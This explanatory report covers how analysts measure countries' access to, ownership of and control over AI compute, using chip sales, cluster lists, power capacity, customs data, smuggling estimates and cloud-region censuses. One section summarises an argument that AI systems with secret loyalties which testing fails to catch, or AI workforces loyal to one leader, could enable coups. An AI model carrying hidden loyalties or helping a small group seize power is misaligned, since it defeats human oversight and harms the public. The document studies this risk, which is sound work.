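# Measuring national access to and control over frontier AI and compute

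## What is being measured: access, ownership and control

Measuring national access to AI means estimating which countries can use the most capable AI systems, while measuring control means finding out who decides what those systems do and who can withhold them from others. No government publishes a statistic on either, so researchers infer both from chip sales, data center records, export licenses, cloud contracts and laws.

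### Chips, data centers and models

An AI chip is a processor that carries out the same calculation on many numbers at once. An ordinary laptop processor is better at long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The best-known AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for 3D graphics. The University of Illinois' *AI hardware*, a 2026 course text, likens a GPU to a kitchen in which one chef reads out the recipe and many cooks follow in step, each with different ingredients. Nvidia sells GPUs to most of the industry. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU).

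AI models suit these chips because a model is mostly a long list of numbers, its weights, which the chip multiplies by the numbers that stand for the user's question. According to the University of Illinois figures, high-end language models in March 2026 had between 400 billion and 4 trillion parameters (the weights plus some other learned values). A model needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each word of output, so a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 2 trillion operations per word. Some designs need fewer because they use only part of the model for each request. Memory is also an obstacle, because the parameters take up roughly a hundred times the memory of an ordinary phone or PC, and all of it has to be fast.

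The strongest models therefore run in data centers, large buildings that hold thousands of AI chips and the servers and networks they need. Hyperscalers are the companies with the most data centers. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on China compiled for Congress, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba among them.

Compute, the computing capacity of all this machinery, is used for training and inference. Training produces the model by running software through enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is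 running the finished model to answer a request or do a piece of work.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through the developer's app or an approved connection. An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on suitable hardware.

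### How a request reaches a chip

Suppose someone in Lisbon asks ChatGPT to plan a trip. The app sends the question over the internet to OpenAI, the model company, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program ask another for a service. OpenAI's software handles the question first. Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components. Such systems can also include a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers.

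The model runs mostly on chips that OpenAI does not own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers. Inside one of their data centers, which may be on another continent, control software passes the question to a group of servers whose chips already hold the weights in memory. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026), an account from a maker of network equipment, describes much the same path from the public network through the control systems to the chips. The chips work out the answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the text travels back to Lisbon while the weights stay in the data center.

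Several parties can break this chain. OpenAI can close the account, the cloud provider can stop serving OpenAI, and a government with legal authority over either company may be able to order that company to do so. The chip maker plays no part in answering the question, but it can refuse to sell more chips.

### Three things a country can have separately

Access means being able to use an AI capability now, on whatever terms. Ownership means holding the property, usually the chips or the data center that houses them. Control means being able to direct the use of an AI capability, or to deny it to others.

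A country can have access, ownership or control without the other two. For example, a pension fund in Norland might buy 50,000 chips in an Ostrian data center and lease them for ten years to an Ostrian operator, which uses them to run a frontier model for customers in Velia. Norland has ownership, but nobody there can use the model, and the lease gives the fund no say in how the chips are used. Velia has access because its companies use the model every day, but they own none of the hardware and would have no remedy if the service stopped. Ostria has control because its law lets the government order the operator to drop any customer, but it owns none of the chips, and its citizens cannot use the model because the developer has not launched it there.

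In practice, too, a country can host compute that it does not fully control. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. A government that counts every data center on its territory may therefore include many whose operators are also subject to US law. For AI companies, owning compute likewise differs from having access to it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of the compute they use, while Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use much of Google's compute because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products.

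Published estimates often do not distinguish clearly between access, ownership and control. Epoch AI has written that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle "control" about two-thirds of the world's compute, but the underlying data measure ownership, which Epoch assigns informally rather than by strict legal criteria. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, writes that the United States "controls" 75% of global AI compute and China 15%. That could mean chips located in each country, chips its companies own anywhere, or chips its government could commandeer, and these three shares could differ widely.

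*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) sets a stricter standard for control. It equates sovereignty with operational control, which is the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on them locally. By that standard Ostria has little control, because it can only order that a customer be cut off.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. The usual remedy is to express every stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the rule:

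H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

An 8-bit number format stores each number in eight bits, which makes the numbers less exact but the arithmetic faster. Epoch chose this format because developers now use it widely for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

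The conversion matters most for mixed stocks. A country with 200,000 H100s and 100,000 TPUv7s has 200,000 + 230,000 = 430,000 H100-equivalents. Two-thirds of its chips are H100s, but they supply less than half of its capacity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch's worldwide total of 15 million in January 2026, of which this country would have just under 3%.

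Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. It leaves out memory, for instance, although a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory will spend much of its time waiting for data when it runs a large model. Choosing 8-bit operations over another number format usually makes little difference to the ratios between chips, because peak speed usually rises in proportion as the format shrinks.

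### Why anyone measures this

One reason is the worry that a few people with exclusive access to very capable AI could seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought.

The argument starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can stop him if enough of them refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to win them over. The three authors see danger in AI workforces that are openly loyal to one leader, and in AI systems with secret loyalties that testing fails to catch. Both of these require governments or armies to have already put AI into important roles, but exclusive access to AI could be dangerous even without that. A small group that alone had AI better than the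 top human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy might take over the military's autonomous systems, or develop new weapons without any staff who could raise the alarm. It might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to become exclusive, partly because they expect fewer leading AI projects. Training costs are rising, the first project to automate AI research could pull away from its rivals, and a government might merge the projects for security. They also expect access to narrow inside each project, because fewer employees will be allowed unrestricted use as models become more dangerous, and fewer will need it as AI takes over research. A chief executive or head of state could still insist on full access and steer compute to favored work. Forethought acknowledges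 that if everyone had these capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check. The argument therefore depends on how unequal access is, which one can try to measure.

The main doubt is whether so large a gap will open and last. The scenario requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, when the argument appeared. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, gives several reasons the gap might stay small. AI that improves AI may never produce runaway progress, or that progress may stall and let laggards catch up. Commercial competition may also keep giving ordinary customers access to strong models. Hadshar adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that experts disagree about which route to concentrated power matters most.

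The evidence so far on the gap between developers leans toward the doubters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models, a short lead by most standards. Forethought argues, however, that a delay of months could become an enormous difference once AI speeds up its own development. Comparisons of released models also cannot show what a few executives use in private. The doubt is a good reason not to treat a coup as likely, but a weaker reason to stop measuring the gap, because a widening gap would show that the doubters are wrong.

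Governments also need these measurements for more ordinary policy decisions. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) finds that states seek more independence in AI for national security, resilience and economic competitiveness, among other aims. A trade ministry wants to know whether another country's export controls could leave its companies short of chips. A defense ministry that analyzes military data on a foreign company's cloud needs to know who else could read the data or interrupt the service. A government that subsidizes AI projects needs to know what it gets for the money. "Sovereign AI" projects, meaning those that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of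 AI Sovereignty Offerings* warns that the products Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this label often rearrange a country's dependencies. Tanner and colleagues judge full self-sufficiency infeasible for almost any country, so they advise governments to map their dependencies layer by layer, which requires data.

### What a country can use, and who decides

Trade and industrial policy depend mostly on what a country as a whole can use, while the coup argument depends on who inside the country decides. Suppose two countries each have 1 million H100-equivalents, split evenly among twenty companies in one and held by a single ministry in the other. Their national totals are identical. An index of concentration would distinguish them, but its scores would stay the same if each country had a thousandth of the compute. Epoch AI's ownership data include a "China" category, which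 groups the chips of companies based in mainland China. Epoch AI stresses that this does not mean the Chinese government owns them. One can use the category to estimate China's total, but it provides almost no information about who in China decides.

For both questions analysts rely on proxies, observable facts that stand in for what they cannot see. A proxy can be quite loose. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count of 225 cloud regions, groups of nearby data centers through which a provider sells service, of which only 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries. Even where the chips exist, Prabhakar and colleagues point out, the presence of a region does not show how many there are or what they cost to rent. The proxies in common use are:

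- Chip stocks: how much compute a country hosts or its companies own.
- Cloud regions: whether customers can rent computing from data centers inside the country.
- Export status: whether supplier governments allow advanced chips to go there freely, under license or not at all.
- Domestic developers: whether any local organization can train a competitive model.
- Government contracts: which models and how much compute state bodies have paid to use.
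- Legal powers: what the government can order AI companies and data center operators to do.

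## Estimating how many AI chips a country has

Analysts estimate a country's stock of AI chips using chip sellers' accounts, announcements of new clusters, the power supply of individual sites, and customs declarations. Each source misses different chips, so a national estimate is more reliable when it uses more than one.

### From Nvidia's revenue to chips and owners

Nvidia publishes its revenue but not how many AI chips it sells, so Epoch AI's Chip Sales dataset starts from revenue. According to the dataset's *Methodology*, Nvidia's data center business took in $115.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, up from $15.0 billion two years before. Of the $115.3 billion, $102.3 billion came from computing hardware.

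Epoch splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors on its earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and industry analysts, so any error in the price causes an error in the chip count. For example, Google reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. At that price, $1 billion of revenue means about 26,700 chips. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so this is about 67,000 H100-equivalents.

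The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its Chip Owners dataset starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. To divide that half among them, Epoch uses outside estimates, such as one by Bloomberg analysts that attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Data centers made up about 88% of total revenue, and Epoch assumes that Microsoft buys no gaming chips, so it puts Microsoft's share of data center revenue at about 21%.

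Epoch then checks the shares against the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. Epoch found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The shares are also hard to estimate because Nvidia's categories vary between quarters. In some quarters Nvidia gave a figure of about 50% for "large cloud service providers", which excludes Meta, and in others for "hyperscalers", which includes it.

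Other chips are easier to attribute. Epoch assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips to its "China" category.

Because nearly every input is uncertain, Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a plausible random value for each price and each customer's share and calculates the result. The median is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns against comparing two owners' intervals carelessly. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, every owner's figure goes up together, so Microsoft may clearly own more than Meta even where their intervals overlap.

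The revenue method is poorly suited to national estimates because it assigns chips to companies rather than places. Microsoft's chips, for example, are in many countries, and Epoch groups smaller buyers into an "Other" category that it does not break down. A mid-sized country's chips are therefore counted partly in the hyperscalers' totals and partly in "Other", so the method gives the country a world total for comparison but no figure of its own.

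### Chips sold and chips running

Even the world total can include chips that are not yet in use, because Epoch counts a chip when the vendor records the revenue, on delivery to the immediate customer. That customer is often a server assembler, and the chip may not start running in a data center until months later.

When sales grow fast, a delay of months between selling chips and running them makes a large difference. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate and chips start running two quarters after they are sold, the total sold is √2.5, or about 1.6, times the total running. If buyers had received 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, only about 12.6 million would have been running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs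 don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives about 12 million for the same delay.

The 20 million figure reflects a correction that Epoch made in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle without properly removing them from "Other". This double counting had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. The 15 million figure that The Decoder reported in January came from an earlier count.

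### Listing clusters one by one

A cluster is a group of AI chips wired together to work on the same job. Companies and governments often announce large clusters, so an analyst can list them and their locations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 that started up between 2019 and early 2025. It includes a cluster if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading cluster at the time. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to qualify. Many university and company clusters in smaller countries are too small to be included.

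According to *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the data, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) searched the web for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and had a language model pick out the systems that the articles mentioned. They added entries from existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. A cluster's performance is the number of chips times the performance of each chip.

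The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, based on a comparison of its total with chip production and sales. Coverage is much better for famous systems, and the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. Coverage of Google's TPUs is poor because Google says little about where it installs them.

In this sample, the United States has about 75% of the performance and China 15%. These figures match the world shares only if the list includes the same fraction of chips in every country. The team thinks the distribution is broadly representative, but a modest difference in coverage would change the shares. For example, if the list includes 15% of the chips in the United States and most other countries but only 10% of those in China, the corrected shares are 70% for the United States and 21% for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026)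 treat the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures because the public file omits the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their values to one significant figure.

The estimated shares also depend on which entries are included. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used 482 clusters from the same database and got 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China.

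People tend to drop these caveats when they repeat the numbers. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, said in February that the United States "currently controls" about 75% of frontier AI compute and put China's share at 15%. Those shares come from the 2025 sample, which left out at least four-fifths of the world's capacity.

### Clusters that do not exist yet

The database also lists planned clusters, and counting these has led to the largest errors. A 2025 ranking of countries gave the United States 39.6 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates 23 million, but chip makers had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of that year.

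The Emirati figure probably comes from adding two rows in Epoch AI's cluster table, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030 (20 million H100-equivalents) and Stargate UAE, planned for 2029 (2.5 million). None of these 22.5 million H100-equivalents existed. The two rows also overlap, because Epoch notes that Stargate UAE is part of the larger campus. Reaching 20 million would require very efficient future chips, since 5 gigawatts provides only 250 watts for each H100-equivalent, far less than an H100 needs today.

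The US entries have similar problems. One row is a rumored Meta campus of 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch marks as unlikely. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has separate rows for successive phases, and a later phase includes the chips of the earlier ones, so adding up the rows counts some chips more than once. Anyone who totals the table by country has to use its columns for status, certainty and possible duplicates. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids both problems by splitting its chip counts into deployed, installing and announced, and by not counting chips a second time under a tenant's name.

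### Sizing a site from its power

When a site's owner does not disclose how many chips are there, the best evidence is the site's power capacity. Satellite images show cooling equipment and substations, and permits often state the size of the backup generators or the grid connection. An analyst can use these to estimate how many megawatts the site can use, and then convert megawatts to chips.

The simplest conversion uses Epoch's rule that an AI data center draws roughly twice as much power as the chips alone, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts:

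700 W × 2 = 1.4 kW per H100

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 H100s

So a 100-megawatt site holds roughly 70,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Pilz and colleagues give Colossus 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each, which fits the rule fairly well.

OpenAI offers a larger test, because it has disclosed the total power of the data centers it uses, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Dividing by 1.4 kilowatts gives 1.36 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) arrives at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The simple rule lands inside the interval but well below the middle, mainly because OpenAI also uses newer chips that do more with each watt. Epoch's figures, which include the rest of the server and some shared equipment, work out as follows:

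| Chip | Power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210 |

Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about three H100-generation chips for every two GB200-generation chips. That mix gives about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.8 million for 1,900 megawatts. The full model's estimate is slightly lower, partly because it includes some older, less efficient chips.

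As a separate check, analysts can estimate how many chips a company rents by dividing its yearly rate of cloud spending by the hourly price of a chip and the 8,760 hours in a year. From OpenAI's reported spending, Epoch estimates 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the estimates are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch trusts the power figure more because converting a year's spending into the number of chips on one date takes extra assumptions.

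A stated number of megawatts can also refer to either IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or gross power, which includes cooling and other losses. Epoch thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s. If the 100 megawatts is gross power and the building needs 1.3 times as much power as its computers, it can run only about 53,000. Power also sets only an upper limit on the number of chips, since a site may be half empty or may use part of its supply for ordinary servers.

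Still, power is a far better guide than the number of buildings. The common figure of 5,427 data centers in the United States counts a small facility for company email the same as Colossus. Compute is located in far fewer places. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*, reported on Epoch's dataset of large AI data centers, which had just over 60 sites worldwide in July 2026. These sites totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, although some were still under construction.

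### Following chips through customs

Factories in Taiwan do the final packaging of nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border to reach a data center. Customs records are therefore one of the few sources that directly show which countries the chips are shipped to.

Customs codes predate the AI industry and cover much more than AI chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade data site OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips and finds $304 billion of imports worldwide in 2023. Nvidia's data center revenue in almost the same twelve months was $47.5 billion, so most of that trade must have been in other chips. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that the codes behind its own figures cover ordinary processors and PCs as well, and cannot isolate AI chips.

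Sudden changes in trade on a particular route are more informative. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia amid increased Nvidia AI*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Ordinary office computers are unlikely to explain this increase.

Estimating the number of chips from the dollar value of imports requires a price per chip that includes the server. We can calculate one from the imports of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. According to press reports, those shipments contained at least 136,000 chips, which works out to about $34,000 per chip. At that price, Malaysia's imports from Taiwan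 in March 2025 could have included at most about 55,000 AI chips.

But chips that enter a country may later leave it. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found only about 86,000 chips' worth of equipment, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Comparing the trade records of the exporting and importing countries can reveal such onward shipments. Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port.

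### Counting smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of that total, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips for sale inside China.

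To estimate the number of missing chips, Epoch added up every case it could find in indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from a single case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. Epoch reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to include undetected cases, assuming that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

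The estimate from sales inside China multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the median estimate is 700,000 chips, and the interval is even wider.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips found on three Chinese online marketplaces. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the ChinaTalk figure starts from the CNAS one, and Epoch's estimate of sales inside China follows the CNAS model.

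China's estimated share of the world's AI chips depends heavily on how many were smuggled. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, about 6% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises that share to 9%, and adding the upper end of the range raises it to 14%. The world total stays the same because Nvidia's revenue already includes the smuggled chips, so anyone who adds them to China's total has to subtract them from another category.

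### The newest country shares

In October 2026, Epoch AI released a dataset that combines customs records from many countries with estimates of domestic production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The US share is still growing. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release.

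| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known clusters, to early 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Visuals for Humans | Known clusters with a location, 2010–2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% |
| Epoch AI | Compute acquired since 2022, mostly from customs records | 72% | about 10% |

The customs-based shares are the best of these for most purposes. They are newer, and they aim to cover all chips, not only those in announced clusters. They are also consistent with the rough estimate of 9% for China based on sales and smuggling. Their main weakness is that they inherit any errors in the customs records, such as chips that officials misclassify or that move on to another country unrecorded.

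The choice of unit explains some other disagreements. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. Estimates by location will also differ from estimates by use. When a Chinese company rents and uses chips in a Malaysian data center, a customs-based count puts them in Malaysia, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them.

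### A procedure for a mid-sized country

These shares do not list most countries by name, so an analyst has to estimate their compute from the bottom up. Marenia, an invented country with a handful of large data centers, serves as an example. The aim is to estimate the compute running there at the end of 2025, regardless of who owns it.

1. List the sites, and keep only those in operation. Merge the phases of each site, and remove announcements by tenants that describe the same chips. Marenia has four working sites with 100 megawatts of IT power between them. It also has a 500-megawatt campus due in 2029, which counts as zero.
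2. Convert the power to a range. If the sites are 60% full and hold only H100s, they have 60 × 690, or about 41,000 H100-equivalents. If they are completely full of GB200s, they have 100 × 1,210, or 121,000.
3. Allow for sites that the list missed. If it found only two-thirds of the capacity, the upper figure becomes about 180,000.
4. Make a second estimate from trade. Add up server imports, subtract re-exports, and stop two quarters before the target date to leave time for installation. Suppose this gives $4 billion, of which AI servers make up between 50% and 90%. At $34,000 per chip, Marenia received 59,000 to 106,000 chips. That is 59,000 H100-equivalents if all of them are H100s, and about 170,000 if the mix is like OpenAI's, which averages 1.6 per chip.
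5. Compare the two. Here they overlap between about 60,000 and 170,000, which is a reasonable range to report. If imports had come out far above what the sites could hold, the analyst should look for re-exports or hidden sites. If the sites had come out far above imports, some of them are probably emptier than their power suggests.
6. Convert to a world share with a matching total. The estimate is for running chips, so the right comparison is the roughly 12 million running worldwide, which gives Marenia 0.5% to 1.4%. Dividing by the 20 million sold would make its share look too small.

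The resulting range is a judgment, not a 90% interval, because nobody has measured how likely each assumption is. In step 2, the assumption about chip type matters most, changing the answer by a factor of 1.75. Asking the operator of the largest site which chips it has installed may therefore narrow the range more than another week of analyzing the customs data.

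## Assigning data centers to countries by location, owner and operator

The estimate for Marenia covered every chip running in the country, whoever owned it. Another analyst might count the chips that Marenian companies own, at home and abroad, or only those they operate or rent. These counts can differ severalfold.

### Five ways to credit one site

A large data center usually involves several companies. One may own the building and another the chips, while a third runs the site and a fourth rents the computing. Analysts can credit the site to the home country of any of them, or to the country where it stands. Each choice points to a government with different powers:

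- Territory: the country where the site stands. Its government can inspect the building, cut off the electricity or seize the machines.
- Owner: the home country of the company that owns the chips or the building. Its government can tax the owner and block a sale, but it has little say in daily use if the owner has leased the site out.
- Operator: the home country of the company that runs the site or sells cloud service from it. Its government may be able to order the operator to keep records, hand over data or drop a customer.
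- Tenant: the home country of the company that rents the chips. Its government can regulate the models that the tenant trains and sells, but cannot guarantee that the tenant keeps the chips when the lease ends.
- Chip vendor: the home country of the company that designed the chips. Its government can forbid further sales, which affects expansion and replacement more than chips already in place.

An operator runs a site through its control plane, the software that starts and stops machines and decides which customers may use them. In the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament*, researcher Amro Awad says that Britain hosts substantial compute, but that foreign cloud providers own the great majority of it and operate it through their control planes. Many governments now want more than data centers on their territory, and CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes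 countries that insist on full operational control and, in some cases, majority local ownership.

### Territory and nationality in law

International law gives a government two main grounds for claiming authority over a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. If Microsoft runs a data center in Sweden, Sweden has a claim under the territorial principle and the United States under the nationality principle. Richardson and colleagues point out that a third government may claim authority because the site stores its citizens' data.

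Claims based on a data center's location are the easiest to enforce, because officials can go to the building. Vili Lehdonvirta of the University of Oxford told TIME that if the infrastructure is on your territory, "then you can enforce compliance." A government that relies on a company's nationality has to work through the company, and the host country may object.

Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* discusses two laws that apply to a provider wherever it stores data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 compels American providers to disclose data under their control. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Both laws mainly concern information. The US government could use a CLOUD Act warrant to obtain a customer's files from the Swedish data center, but it would need some other legal power to make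 Microsoft stop running a model there.

According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a legal claim gives a government control depends on the government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any international agreements. They also suggest that operators could do some of the enforcement by keeping records and checking whether AI companies honor their commitments about computing.

Customers can often choose where a provider processes their requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own setting lets them choose between the United States and the whole world, while cloud platforms offer smaller areas. A German hospital that picks Amazon's Frankfurt cloud region keeps its processing under German territorial jurisdiction, but Amazon is still an American company.

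### The Oxford censuses of cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each cloud region they recorded whether customers could rent any of five types of Nvidia GPU. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of these regions, in 30 countries, had GPUs. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22.

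The three researchers then divided the world by the best chip on offer:

- The Compute North had A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training at the time. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, India and the Netherlands. Outside the United States, only the Netherlands had a region with H100s.
- The Compute South had only the V100, a chip from 2017 that may be too slow for training but can still run models. It had 13 members, including Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland.
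- The Compute Desert was everywhere else. The United Arab Emirates was part of it despite having three cloud regions, because none of them offered GPUs.

The division is meant to show what a government can do with territorial jurisdiction. A country in the Compute North could require an audit before a developer trains a model on local chips. A country in the Compute South could decide which models run on its territory but would have less influence over how developers build them. Most countries in the Compute Desert would have neither option, although rich ones could build their own capacity or put diplomatic pressure on countries that have it.

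The census would record a region with a few dozen H100s and one with 50,000 in the same way, because providers publish which types of chip they rent out but not how many. The team interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, and none was willing or able to give numbers. The experts said that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them. They also generally agreed that a US region probably has more of any given chip than a region elsewhere. Epoch AI's customs-based shares support this view. The census counts more regions in China than in the United States, but the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. The census also omits Google's TPUs and all private clusters, so it would miss a site like Colossus.

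The OECD now runs an automated version, which queries the providers' systems directly and counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. OECD's *AI compute* gives each zone the rating of its best chip. The top tier includes both the A100 of 2020 and Nvidia's much newer B300, so a zone with a few A100s can score as high as one full of B300s. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the method is cheap and easy to check. It works well for finding out whether a local university can rent a suitable chip without sending its data abroad.

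*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) defined three levels of compute sovereignty: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. It also added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, bringing the total to nine, which together had about 70% of the world market.

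This is the census behind ITPro's count of 132 regions with AI chips. Of the 33 countries with AI chips, 24 had hardware suitable for training and nine had only enough for inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the same regions by the nationality of the provider, and the picture changes a great deal:

| AI-equipped regions (132 in total) | United States | China | Europe |
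|---|---|---|---|
| On its territory | 26 (20%) | 22 (17%) | 27 (20%), EU only |
| Run by its companies, anywhere | 87 (66%) | 39 (30%) | 6 (5%) |

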